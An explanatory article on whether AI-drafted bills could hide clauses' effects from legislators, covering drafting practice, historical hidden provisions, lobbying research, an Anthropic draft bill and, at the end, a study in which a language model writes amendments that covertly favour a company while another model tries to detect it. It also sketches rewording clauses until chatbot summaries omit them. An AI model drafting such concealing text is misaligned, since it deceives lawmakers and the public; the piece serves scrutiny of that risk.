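# Can AI-drafted legislation hide intended consequences from lawmakers and reviewers?

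## How bills are written and checked, and how much AI now drafts

AI-drafted legislation is bill or amendment text that a language model wrote in whole or in part. Language models are AI systems that produce and analyse text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Legislators, their staff and lobbying groups began using them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2026 their use was routine in the US Congress and many state legislatures.

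Most of the public discussion is about mistakes, such as wrong citations, sloppy definitions and invented statutes. A separate worry is that a staff member, a lobbyist or the company that sells the drafting software could use a model to write a clause that hides its real effect from the people voting on it. A model might also bias a clause without anyone asking it to. Whether anyone would catch such a clause depends on who reads the bill before the vote, and how closely.

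### From an idea to a printed bill

Suppose a member of the US House of Representatives hears from hospitals in their district that storms keep cutting off their power, and decides to propose federal grants for backup generators. To turn this policy into bill text, the member's staff may write a first draft. The federal agency that would run the grants may send statutory language as technical assistance. A trade association may provide a model bill, which is ready-made text that an interest group offers legislators to introduce. Model bills are a common cause of text reuse, where two documents contain the same or nearly the same wording.

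Wherever the text comes from, it normally goes next to legislative counsel, the non-partisan lawyers who turn proposals into bills. The House and the Senate each have an office of them. Much of their work is asking the sponsor about cases the sponsor has not considered, such as whether a rural clinic counts as a hospital, whether the territories qualify, and what happens to the generator if the hospital closes. The lawyers then fit the answers into existing law, often by changing it a phrase at a time.

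In tax law, this questioning used to happen before anyone drafted the statute. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* describes the method of Ward Hussey, the principal drafter of tax bills for much of the postwar period. Members of Congress could settle the policy in a "conceptual markup", a committee session held without bill text. Hussey grilled the staff about ramifications and alternatives before he and his colleague John Buckley wrote the law. In the mid-1990s, the House tax committee stopped holding purely conceptual markups and began to require legislative language in advance. Outside groups supplied more proposals, and control of the wording spread from one or two dominant drafters to many people.

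That change in sequence matters for concealment because a lawyer who receives finished text has to infer each clause's purpose from its wording, whereas a lawyer who writes from a settled policy already knows it. The sponsor's office may be of little help if it did not write the text either.

A bill can also skip legal review. Warren Burke, who heads the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, told House appropriators in 2025 that the office had opened its first "formatting only" track, which lets clients who already have text request only the layout of a bill (*Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*). Burke presented this as a way to free the lawyers for clients who want full review, which makes sense. But it means that a printed bill's professional look doesn't prove that a House lawyer has considered what the bill does.

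### Amendments, and what members actually read

After the member introduces the bill, the House refers it to a committee, and most bills go no further. If the committee takes it up, members debate and amend it at a markup, committee staff write a report explaining it, and the Congressional Budget Office estimates its cost. The House Rules Committee usually decides which further amendments may come to the floor. The Senate has its own procedure, and both chambers must pass identical text before the President can sign it. Few proposals go through this whole process as separate bills. Leaders often combine them into an omnibus bill, a long bill that joins many unrelated measures and is put to a single vote, so the generator grants may reach the floor as four pages somewhere past page 900.

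Amendments are the quicker way to get a provision into law. Microlegislation is a small piece of proposed law that serves a narrow interest, often in the form of an amendment, and big annual bills attract a lot of it. According to Burke's account of the 2025 National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly bill that sets defence policy, the Armed Services Committee approved a 1,008-page bill by 57 votes to 1. Members then filed more than 1,387 amendments with the Rules Committee, the House agreed to 338 of them, and the version it passed ran to 1,484 pages. Going by page count, about a third of what the House passed was not in the bill the committee approved.

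Hardly any member reads 1,484 pages, and reading them would be of limited help because much federal legislation consists of instructions to edit other laws, such as striking one date, inserting another, or adding a sentence after paragraph (3). The tax scholar George Yin, quoted on TaxProf Blog, describes such bills as "just a series of snippets" that only a specialist could read in context. The committee report used to explain the meaning to everybody else. The House now also has software, the Comparative Print Suite, that shows how a bill would change the US Code, the compilation of federal statutes. It will show that a date moved from 2027 to 2031, but not why somebody wanted it moved.

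So members rely on summaries from their staff, party leaders, the sponsor and, increasingly, chatbots. Kansas lawmakers told the Kansas News Service (2026) that they had used chatbots to summarise a bill before a hearing or vote. Marchel Hoff (2025) reported in *Iowa Legislature used AI program for 2025 session* that Iowa House caucus staff used a program called Legible to ask questions about bills during a session with more than 2,000 pieces of legislation. The sponsor's own summary may also be machine-written. In the summer of 2026, Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office filed an amendment to the defence bill with a description that still contained the words "Claude responded" (The Washington Post, *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*). A clause that a careful reader of the bill would catch can therefore go unnoticed if the summary leaves it out.

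Congress now has fewer people who might read past a bill's summary. According to Noveck's testimony to Congress (2025), committee staff are roughly 40 percent smaller than in 1980, and the in-house expertise of the three agencies that do research, auditing and cost estimates for Congress has shrunk by 45 percent since the mid-1970s.

Outside groups have a harder time getting their wording into bills in a parliamentary system with a central drafting office. In the United Kingdom, the government introduces most of the bills that become law, and its own lawyers, in the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, draft them from written instructions sent by the department in charge. An outside group that wants its wording in a government bill has to persuade the department first, and even then counsel will probably choose different words. The instructions also leave a record, inside government, of what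 the department wanted each clause to do. Backbenchers and peers can still table amendments that a lobbyist wrote, though a government with a majority can usually vote them down. The weakness of this system is that ministers know far more about the text than the parliament that has to pass it, and a minister who wants to avoid drawing attention to a clause has skilled drafters to write it.

### Hidden provisions, drafting errors and open favours

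A hidden provision is a clause with an effect that its author intends but does not expect the people voting on it to notice. Suppose the generator bill pays only for machines with a rated output between 480 and 500 kilowatts, and one company makes such a machine. If the company's lobbyist supplied that range because the machine falls within it, and nobody told the members, the clause is a hidden provision. A clause's beneficiary is the person, company or group that gains from it, in this case the generator company.

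Under different circumstances, the same words could be an openly argued favour or a drafting error. They would be an openly argued favour if the sponsor had argued in committee that the company employs 600 people in the district and deserves the orders. Colleagues might dislike the favour, but they would know what they were voting on. The words would be a drafting error, a clause whose effect nobody intended, if a hurried aide had copied the range from a product brochure without realising that it excluded every other manufacturer.

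The three cases can look identical in the text of a bill. They differ in who knew what, and the evidence for that lies in emails, meetings and now chat logs, most of which a reviewer never sees. A reviewer with only the bill can often work out what a clause does and sometimes who gains, but intent is much harder to establish. Asking whether anyone has told the members about an effect is usually more productive than accusing someone of hiding it.

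People can also exploit drafting errors after a bill becomes law. A tax shelter is a set of transactions arranged to get a tax result that the legislature did not intend, and the advisers who build one may be using a gap that no one planned. The public then loses as much money as it would if the drafter had hidden the gap deliberately.

Nobody can count the hidden provisions in existing law, because the successful ones go unnoticed. Researchers therefore test reviewers with planted flaws, which are defects they put into a text on purpose. A reviewer may be a person or an AI reviewer, meaning a language model asked to find flaws, effects or beneficiaries in a bill. A reviewer's detection rate is the share of real hidden provisions or planted flaws that it finds, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless clauses that it wrongly flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer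 that flagged every clause would have a perfect detection rate but would also flag every harmless clause.

### How much of the drafting AI does

There is no reliable figure for the share of bills that AI has drafted. The available figures measure related things, but people tend to quote them as if they measured drafting.

The best-known figure comes from a survey of legislative staff by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves US state legislatures. In 2024, 20 percent of respondents said they used generative AI in their work. In 2025, 44 percent did, a result that NCSL's Will Clark announced at the association's summit before NCSL had published it, according to Route Fifty's *State officials should use ‘safety goggles’ when implementing AI, Minnesota official says* (2025). The samples are small. The 2024 survey had 79 responses from 40 states. The 2025 survey appears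 to have had about 68 responses, because Clark said that 16 respondents had an office policy on AI in both years, and McNally's *A State of the Art Welcome* puts the 2025 share with a policy at 23.5 percent. If that is right, the number of respondents using generative AI rose from about 16 to about 30.

Clark thinks the true rate is higher because the figure counts only people willing to admit they use AI, which is plausible. But "use" covers many tasks. Those Clark listed to Marchel Hoff after the 2024 survey were research, legislative tracking, analysis and early bill drafting, and a researcher who asks Copilot for background on water law counts the same as one who asks it to draft a bill.

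Surveys of legislators are similarly imprecise. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reported that most of the 40 Ohio General Assembly members who answered a March 2026 poll said they used AI in their work. Individual accounts are more specific. Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota, where lawmakers have no full-time staff, told The Washington Post that she uses AI for almost everything, including writing legislation.

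Official figures outside the United States are far lower. *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2025) cites a 2024 survey of 115 parliaments or chambers by the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the global organisation of national parliaments. Three percent used AI for drafting bills and managing amendments, and 27 percent planned to. This is lower than NCSL's 44 percent partly because the Inter-Parliamentary Union asked what institutions had adopted, while NCSL asked what individuals did at work. Bar-Siman-Tov also raises the possibility that members use ChatGPT privately and that their parliaments never report it.

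The first disclosed case in Congress came in 2023, when Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced a resolution whose text ChatGPT had generated. Lieu called it the first piece of federal legislation written by AI, as McQue recounts in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* The resolution expressed support for Congress paying attention to AI and would not have changed any law.

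Later uses come closer to binding text. In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a conservative caucus in the House, presented a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts that it had prepared with its own AI tool, the "Byrd Bot". Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reports that the tool is meant to sift documents and generate legislation that complies with the Byrd Rule, under which every provision in a certain kind of budget bill must affect the budget. A bill that complies can pass the Senate with a simple majority. One Republican aide told The Washington Post that he writes appropriations amendments with Copilot. House guidance allows staff to use AI to help write a bill but forbids them to use it for finalising legislation. Nobody the newspaper asked could name a case of formal discipline for breaking the AI rules,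 and most of the staff it interviewed did not know the rules.

The most ambitious outside attempt to measure AI use in Congress is Decker's blog post *Who Uses AI in Congress?* Decker ran the whole Congressional Record and the full text of every bill from the 118th and 119th Congresses (January 2023 onwards) through Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates whether AI wrote a passage and can be wrong. Pangram classified about 3 percent of floor speeches in the Record as largely AI-written, against 26 percent of extensions of remarks, the written insertions where members congratulate retiring teachers and winning teams. Over the latest three months, it classified a quarter of all documents that members submitted to the Record as AI-generated.

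Those figures are for speeches and tributes. Decker gives no share for bills, so the post does not support the claim that AI writes a quarter of legislation. Decker does compare the politics of AI-written bills with those of other bills. Claude scored each text on five scales, including economic policy, spending and partisanship, and the AI-written bills were no different in substance from the rest. A slight lean towards socially progressive language came from resolutions, not from substantive legislation. Decker concludes that there is so far no need to worry about AI influencing legislation.

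That conclusion is too broad to settle the question of concealment. A score for how liberal or conservative a bill is cannot detect a kilowatt range on page 900, and anyone competent at hiding a provision would avoid changing the bill's politics. The post is also preliminary. Decker has already withdrawn one result, on whether staff carry their AI habits from office to office, after finding a statistical error.

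### The strain on the House drafting office

Decker also found that members who use AI do not introduce more bills, after accounting for how many they introduced before. This does not rule out the flood that others complain of, because introductions are a poor measure of drafting work. In the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024), the House Office of the Legislative Counsel prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three for each of the 10,564 that members introduced. The office also prepared 21,484 amendments, 46 percent more than in the 114th Congress eight years earlier.

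Much of this growth has nothing to do with AI. The number of bills introduced in the House had been rising in every Congress since the 114th, well before ChatGPT existed. The House has responded by hiring. Burke's office had 47 attorneys in 2018 and 73 in April 2025. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* reports that Burke put the number at 78 when testifying again on 17 March 2026, at the House Appropriations Committee's *Budget Hearing* (2026).

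Experience, by contrast, has declined. The share of attorneys with less than ten years of service rose from 40 percent in 2018 to 58 percent by the 2026 testimony, while the share with thirty years or more fell from 19 percent in 2018 to 9 percent in 2025. New recruits cannot quickly make up for this. Ballou (2024), Burke's predecessor, described a two-year apprenticeship that typically occupies two senior attorneys for each new one, and said the four lawyers who left in 2023 had 52 years of drafting experience between them. The senior attorneys who train recruits are also the ones who know a given field of law well enough to spot something odd in it.

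How much AI has added to the office's workload is less clear than headlines suggest. The office received 23,239 requests in the first 13 months of the 119th Congress, 5.7 percent more than the 21,979 it received in the same stretch of the previous Congress. A widely quoted rise of 72 percent covers only the first 60 days, in early 2025. If AI is overwhelming the lawyers, it is mainly by making each draft take longer. Burke wrote in March 2026 that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload", and that text from outside, whether written by a person or a computer, often takes significantly longer to review and revise. In August Politico reported on the strain after talking to eight current and former officials who had dealt with the office's lawyers in their jobs. One person, who had advised the office on AI, said its lawyers spend more time fixing AI-drafted legislation than they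 would need to write it from scratch. That is believable, but it comes from a single unnamed person, and no published timings support it.

These people describe errors, and none of them alleged that anyone had planted a clause. Ballou told Politico that AI will miss whether a pot of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. Another person gave the example of a bill that defines "State" as the 50 states, which can exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a programme. The lawyer and technologist Ari Hershowitz complained of incorrect references to existing statutes. Politico also reported that no bill that either chamber has voted on has turned out to be written entirely by AI. That is only modestly reassuring, because a single amendment would be enough to plant a clause and staff prefer not to talk about their use of these tools.

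Overload still makes concealment easier, because finding a hidden provision and fixing a citation both require the limited attention of someone who knows the field. An attorney with forty broken references to repair before a markup is unlikely to spend an hour questioning a kilowatt range. Frequent errors also make deliberate provisions harder to spot. When most strange clauses are accidents, a reviewer will probably assume that a new one is too, and an author who is caught can blame the chatbot.

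Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, is less worried. He pointed out to McQue that 20-year-old interns already write a lot of legislation, and that senior staff and then members vet the early drafts. That vetting works best against errors, because everyone involved wants to remove them. Legislative counsel are also a weaker barrier to deliberate concealment than their reputation suggests, even when they have plenty of time, because their job is to express the client's policy faithfully. If the sponsor wants a clause that quietly favours one manufacturer, a good drafter will write one that works.

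A rested and experienced lawyer can make a difference when the sponsor does not know about a clause either, because a lobbyist or a piece of software put it there. The lawyer asks what the kilowatt range is for, and the aide has no answer. Monique Priestley, a Democratic member of the Vermont House, told McQue that policy staff there worry about lobbyists bringing AI-written amendments straight to a committee, since the text could then pass without a lawyer reviewing it. She knew of no case of lobbyists doing this. Priestley also considers it a serious risk that an AI company could shape what its model drafts to suit its own policy interests.

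## How provisions have passed unnoticed before

Legislators were passing provisions they had not noticed long before AI could draft legislation. The recorded cases are a biased sample because someone eventually caught each one, but they show why legislators missed the provisions and what led to their discovery.

### Bulk and speed: the 1997 tobacco credit

In the summer of 1997, US cigarette makers were seeking a national settlement with 40 state attorneys general while Congress was finishing a budget deal. The deal would raise the 24-cent federal tax on a pack of cigarettes by 15 cents, in stages, to fund health care for uninsured children. A clause in it let the companies count the tax money, which smokers would have paid, against whatever the companies would owe under the settlement. The Spokesman-Review reported that the new tax would raise about $2.5 billion a year. The credit could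 have reached $50 billion in total.

Congress passed the deal as two large bills on 31 July. Accounts differ on which bill contained the credit. The Congressional Record, on the government site govinfo, places it in the Balanced Budget Act, whereas Business Standard's *House Kills Tobacco Credit* calls it part of a new tax law. Both would be right if the tax bill wrote the credit into the budget act, which would also have made the credit harder to find. Someone had added it at the last minute. A Bangor Daily News editorial (1997) blamed Republican leaders, but nobody claimed the clause as their own.

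Opponents of the tobacco industry found the credit within days, in a copy of the bill on a web page controlled by the Speaker of the House, Newt Gingrich. The bill had moved so fast that this was the only written version open to the public. On 10 September the Senate voted 95 to 3 to repeal the credit, and the House agreed by voice vote a week later.

The Senate had passed the tax bill by 92 votes to 8, according to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 211*. If that bill contained the credit, at least 87 senators voted for it in July and against it in September. Many of them probably had not known about it. But others could have known, accepted the credit to get a budget deal, and switched once the public was angry. The Los Angeles Times' *House Repeals Tax Break for Tobacco* described revulsion so widespread that it reached the Republican leadership. A single vote on an omnibus bill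 doesn't show which senators missed a clause and which put up with it.

Congress used the same method to repeal the tobacco credit. The House approved the repeal while debating a $279 billion spending bill for labour, education and health, and the Senate's repeal amendment was pending alongside others on national school testing and a Teamsters union election. An unrelated clause in a large bill is therefore a reason to look closer, but it's weak evidence of bad faith. A reviewer looking for a provision like the tobacco credit would do better to start with text added after the last committee vote, and to read each new tax or fee alongside any clause that lets somebody offset it.

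### Undisclosed authorship: the 2013 swaps bill

H.R. 992, the bill that Citigroup helped to write, was short and covered one subject. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. Section 716 required banks with access to federal deposit insurance or Federal Reserve lending to move their derivatives business into separate companies without that support. (Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on some other price.) H.R. 992 would have severely limited this rule, according to MapLight's *House to Vote on Derivatives Bill That Was Written by Citigroup Lobbyists*.

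In May 2013 The New York Times reported that Citigroup's recommendations accounted for more than 70 of the 85 lines in a House bill. Lawmakers had copied two paragraphs nearly word for word, making two words plural. By then the House Financial Services Committee had approved the bill over the Treasury's objections, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *AFR in the News* (2013). Daniel Kildee, a Michigan Democrat on the committee, told NPR in an interview carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) that nobody had mentioned Citigroup's role before he first voted for the bill. He thought members should not have to learn this from a newspaper. He later voted against the bill on the House floor, according to WAMC's *When lobbyists literally write the bill* (2013).

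The House passed the bill anyway on 30 October, five months after the Times story, with 70 Democrats in favour and 119 against. The bill still needed Senate approval, so there was not yet a law to undo.

Anyone who read the 85 lines next to section 716 could see that they helped banks with large derivatives businesses, and the Treasury had said it opposed them, so it would be a stretch to call the provision hidden. But members didn't know who had drafted it. Kildee changed his vote when he found out, while most of his colleagues who supported the bill were evidently not troubled. A bank's authorship is still a reason for reviewers to read more carefully, because a bank that drafts its own exemption knows which of its trades each phrase will cover.

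The same problem arose in 2023, when legislators in a Brazilian municipality passed a law without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. Sanders and Schneier (2025), a data scientist and a security technologist, recount the episode in *AI Will Write Complex Laws* and doubt that disclosure would have changed the outcome. Kildee's vote suggests that it sometimes would, at least when the undisclosed author has money at stake.

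### General wording that fits one company

Bills rarely name the company they help or harm. Another Sanders and Schneier essay, Schneier on Security's *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, describes a 2013 Massachusetts bill to restrict commercial use of data collected from schoolchildren through online services. Privacy advocates liked the bill, but according to the essay, a legislator had introduced it at the request of Microsoft lobbyists, who wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms. The essay does not report who exposed Microsoft's role or what became of the bill.

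Microsoft's motive doesn't make the privacy argument wrong. Many sound rules hurt one firm more than its rivals, usually because that firm was doing more of what the rule forbids. But a member who saw only a children's privacy bill missed the vote's effect on competition. Reviewers can find such an effect by listing the main companies in the market and checking which of them would have to change anything. If only one would, someone should ask its competitors whether they have been talking to the sponsor.

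The word "qualified" also deserves attention. A section of the 1997 tax bill let people who sold stock in a certain kind of qualified company avoid counting the gain for tax. In such clauses the benefit is easy to see, but a definition limits who can claim it, and each added condition excludes more people. President Clinton cancelled that section and one other in August 1997 under a new power to strike single items from a law. The Supreme Court held the power unconstitutional in June 1998, which restored both sections.

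### Definitions, cross-references and dates

The generator bill, the invented example of federal grants for backup power at hospitals, can show three more devices.

The simplest way to change a provision unnoticed is to change the definition of a term it uses. Suppose a grant clause covers any "hospital", and an amendment 300 pages earlier redefines "hospital", for that whole part of the bill, as a facility with at least 200 beds. Every small rural hospital loses its grant, although the wording of the grant clause hasn't changed. A reviewer who has already checked that clause has no reason to look again. Reviewers therefore have to search for every defined term each time the text changes, including terms in clauses that nobody edited.

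A cross-reference puts the important words outside the bill. The grants might go to generators "that meet the standard in section 40(c)" of some older energy law, and section 40(c) might describe a part that only one manufacturer is licensed to make. H.R. 992 was less deceptive, but readers also had to consult another law, section 716 of Dodd-Frank, to understand it.

Effective dates attract even less attention, because they come at the end and look routine. If the grants cover machines ordered on or after 3 March, a hospital chain that placed a large order on 3 March will get federal money for something it was going to buy anyway. Most dates have an ordinary explanation, such as the start of a fiscal year or the day the bill becomes law, and the sponsor should explain any that don't.

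A few words can escape notice even in a heavily scrutinized bill. Sanders and Schneier point out that a typo in four words brought the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform known as Obamacare, close to defeat in the Supreme Court in 2015 and put the health care of more than 7 million people at risk. They treat it as a drafting error. Supporters and opponents had fought over the bill for more than a year, and it had far more readers than an amendment about generators will ever have. A deliberate change of the same size could have passed through that process too.

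### What McKay found in the health reform amendments

Individual cases cannot show how common such favours are, or what lobbyists do to get them. Amy McKay, the University of Exeter political scientist who coined the term "microlegislation", used the Affordable Care Act to study many amendments at once.

McKay collected 866 groups' written positions on the proposed health reforms and details of the 564 amendments that senators offered in the Senate Finance Committee in 2009. She then traced donations from lobbyists and political action committees, which pool money for campaigns, and linked them to the lobbyists' clients. A 2007 law had made registered lobbyists' personal donations visible for the first time. According to the University of Exeter's *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians*, McKay also used senators' daily schedules and fundraising records,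 and ran plagiarism-detection software to find places where a senator had done a written favour for a group that had hosted a fundraiser.

In *The Effect of Lobbyist Fundraising on Legislators*, McKay reports that lobbyists who hosted fundraisers for committee members were four times as likely as others who lobbied the committee to see a member introduce their request as an amendment. Donations to particular senators were also associated with a higher chance that the committee adopted an amendment. Seemingly innocuous phrases were more likely than others to be associated with interest-group money, although most of the amendments containing them never entered the bill. This last finding is the closest McKay's work comes to hidden provisions, and it suggests that innocuous wording deserves some suspicion.

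It is hard to tell what effect the donations had. A senator might want to protect several heart valve factories in their state. The manufacturers donate because they want a friendly senator re-elected, and the senator's staff borrow the manufacturers' wording because it is ready to use. The senator would then have taken donations and proposed an amendment in the donors' words, even if they would have proposed the same amendment without the money. The plagiarism software can show that the wording came from the manufacturers, but not why the senator used it. MapLight's *Democrats Voting for Derivatives Bill Receive More Money From Citigroup* (2013) has the same problem, since a bank has good reason to support members who already agree with it.

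One of McKay's results counts against the innocent explanation that groups were simply rewarding friends. If they were, the link between donations and adoption should be strongest where the senator cared most, but donations had a larger effect when senators had no strong preference of their own. The donation may still have worked by getting the lobbyist a meeting, at which the senator heard one side of an obscure question. McKay found that donors were more likely than non-donors to get repeat meetings. This may be little better for the public than a purchased amendment, but it is a different accusation.

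*Vote Buying in the US Congress* uses a different design that comes closer to showing cause and effect. If interest groups are paying for votes, they should buy just enough for a bill to pass, which would produce a jump in vote totals and donations at the passing threshold. Friendship between donors and members would not produce a jump there. Across two decades of House roll calls, the study linked narrowly passed bills to well-timed contributions. Its evidence concerns votes on whole bills, though, and doesn't bear directly on individual clauses.

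A review of McKay's book from the Independent Institute argues that the concern about money is overdone, because lobbyists on opposing sides give members useful information and total spending on lobbying and campaigns is comparable to what companies spend advertising yogurt, toothpaste and dish detergent. The point about opposing lobbyists is weakest for microlegislation, because no lobbyist argues against a clause that no rival has noticed.

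A reviewer can use donation records to decide which clauses to read first. If a senator's amendment matches a donor's wording, that is a good reason to ask the senator's office what the clause is for, but a report should not present the match as proof of a bribe.

### Does AI make such clauses cheaper?

Sanders and Schneier started from McKay's work when they argued in 2023 that AI would make lobbying "more guileful, and perhaps more successful". They describe an automated system that proposes small changes to legal text, predicts whether a reader would recognise each one as important, and estimates what each would be worth to a company. The system then works out which legislators to approach, and how. It could produce millions of possible amendments and keep the few worth the most to the company.

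AI can now draft such provisions. Sanders and Schneier expected someone to train a model specially on past amendments, but an off-the-shelf tool such as Copilot has turned out to be enough. Predicting what readers will notice is harder. Sanders and Schneier reason that models summarise documents in ways that match human expectations, so a model should be able to judge how visible a change is. A lobbyist could also do this crudely, by having legislators' usual chatbots summarise the bill and rewording the clause until the summaries leave it out. That might well work on a member who relies on summaries, but it would be much less reliable against hostile readers with a reason to look, like the opponents who found the tobacco credit.

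Estimating the financial value of each clause is the weakest part of the argument, and Sanders and Schneier admit that it is the more complicated one. The software has to extract financial consequences from legal language and feed them into an economic model of the companies affected. This would have been simple for the tobacco credit, because the government had already estimated how much the cigarette tax would raise. The value of a changed definition in environmental law might depend on how regulators, courts and competitors respond over ten years. But a lobbyist with one client can skip most of this work, since the client already knows which rules cost it money. The valuation problem therefore hardly affects a tax department using a chatbot, though it is an obstacle to a machine that searches the whole statute book for profitable changes.

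On strategy, Sanders and Schneier say in their essay that McKay showed computer models can predict the likely fate of an amendment. This goes further than her results, which were that certain factors, such as donations, were associated with a higher chance of adoption in one committee working on one bill. A factor can reliably raise the odds and still leave most individual outcomes hard to predict, just as smoking raises the risk of lung cancer but doctors can't tell which smokers will get it. Sanders and Schneier call the full-scale use of such tools theoretical but plausible, which is fair. They also accept that a human lobbyist would still need to supply the access and the money.

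According to the essay, a team of lobbyists can take days or weeks to produce and analyse alternative pieces of microlegislation, and AI could do it instantly and cheaply. The essay gives no timings to support this, but AI would surely make the work faster and cheaper. Cheaper drafting would have made no difference to the tobacco credit, because anyone who stood to gain $50 billion could already pay a lawyer to draft it. It matters for a clause worth perhaps $200,000 a year, which would not have justified weeks of a lobbyist's time but might justify an afternoon. Opponents are also least likely to look for small clauses.

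Each provision still needs a sponsor and a place in a bill. Most amendments filed to the 2025 defence bill never got into it, and drafting tools don't change how many a bill can take. The pressure is therefore likely to appear first where sponsors are easy to reach and staff are scarce. Sanders and Schneier expect the same, and note that seats in state and local bodies cost tens of thousands of dollars to win, so one donor can matter a great deal.

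When The Washington Times (2023) covered the essay, Schneier and his co-author had not seen any lobbying firm use such a system. Schneier expected tax and regulatory bills to come first. By January 2025 they were writing that vendors already sold legislative analysis tools that could find loopholes or craft them for private interests. They also sounded calmer, describing the risks of AI-written law as "not dramatically different from what we endure today". The historical cases support this view, since people managed all of them without AI, but it is unclear how many more there will be.

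### The Anthropic draft and the problem of intent

Knowing who wrote a clause may not settle what it was for, although reviewers tend to imagine it would. In 2026, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, circulated a bill in Congress. Anthropic was known to have written it and its executives discussed the text in public, but people still disagree about what one part of it was meant to do.

In June 2026 Anthropic published a set of proposals called the Advanced AI Framework. The company also urged Congress not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. It then turned the framework into bill text and shared it with a few congressional offices. Politico obtained the confidential draft and published it on 16 October.

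*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting by developers of the most advanced AI models, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. Much of this was ordinary, since the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, would override similar laws. But Hashim (2026) noted in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's text, unlike the FRONTIER Act, would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

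This matters because another part of the draft let the US Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the two parts together and concluded that the bill would probably make such a court order harder to get than under existing law. Someone who read only the part about court orders would think that the bill gave the authorities a new way to stop a dangerous model.

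Hashim thought the draft read like business interests winning out over safety. Anthropic's own account changed after its spokesperson first told Politico that the bill represented the framework's proposals, which the spokesperson called "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Within four days of the leak, Anthony Cimino, the head of federal affairs, said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In his full statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Cimino said any override should be narrow. He wanted it to be clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model.

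In December the chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the override too broad and took responsibility for the mistake. He wrote in a post that he had not read the text, and that it was a quick attempt to put the framework into legislative language after requests from congressional offices and was never a complete bill. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026) includes a full Chinese translation of the post.

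All of this is consistent with a drafting error. The text went further than the company's public position, and the company quickly agreed to change it. But it is also consistent with the company asking for more than it had admitted to wanting and backing down when people noticed, since it would have called the wording imprecise in that case too. Amodei had not read the draft, but that is evidence only of what he knew, and someone else chose the wording.

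However, the case that the provision was hidden in the strict sense is weak. The offices knew that Anthropic had written the draft, and an override of state law is among the first things a congressional aide would check for in an AI bill. Anthropic had also been open about accepting some kind of override. The text could just as well have been a broad opening offer that no one expected the recipients to miss.

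The court requirement is different because nobody at Anthropic has called it a mistake. Amodei defends it, arguing that agencies with unlimited power to block a product often end up approving things more loosely than agencies that have to justify each decision to a court. Critics may find that argument convenient for a company whose products the agency would be blocking. But he has made it in public, so the clause is closer to an open favour than a concealed one. The same document can contain a mistake, a bargaining position and a sincere belief, so reviewers have to judge each clause separately.

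Better evidence would have to come from inside the company: the instructions given to the staff who wrote the override, its earlier drafts, and anything they told congressional offices about its effect. Amodei did not say whether the staff used Claude. If they did, Claude could have produced the broad wording, and the staff could have passed on a clause that favoured Anthropic without anyone there having chosen it.

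## Whether a language model can write a clause that hides who benefits

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether a model worded its draft bill to favour the company. Researchers can avoid this problem in an experiment by choosing the beneficiary themselves and checking whether a reader can identify it. The closest such experiment on legislation grew out of an earlier one, in which the model lobbied openly.

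### A model that lobbies in its client's name

Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, tested whether text-davinci-003, a model that OpenAI released two days before ChatGPT, could do two parts of a lobbyist's job. One was identifying the bills that matter to a client. For each of 485 pairings of a bill with a company, the model read the bill's title and summary and the company's description of its business, then decided whether the bill was relevant. It was right 75.1 percent of the time. Answering "no" every time would have been right 70.9 percent of the time, so the model did better by only about 20 pairs. But OpenAI's previous model had scored only 52.2 percent, and Nay expected new releases to keep improving.

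In the other part, the model wrote to a bill's sponsor. On behalf of Alkermes, a drug company, it produced a letter welcoming a plan to let Medicare negotiate drug prices, a position drug companies don't normally pay lobbyists to take. Nay then told the model that the company wanted higher profits and instructed it to give broader reasons for its requests. In the next letter, the model asked that negotiators consider the cost of researching, manufacturing and marketing drugs, so that prices would be "fair and reasonable".

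The second letter gave a public-interest reason for a request made in a company's interest, as human lobbyists routinely do. But it still had Alkermes's name on it, so the sponsor would have known whose interests to consider.

### A model that hides its client

*Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying* (Dogra, Pillutla, Nay and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which one language model, the lobbyist, proposes amendments that favour a chosen company without naming it. A second model, the critic, reads the amendments and tries to identify the company. The paper was first posted in 2024 and was published at a computational linguistics conference in July 2025.

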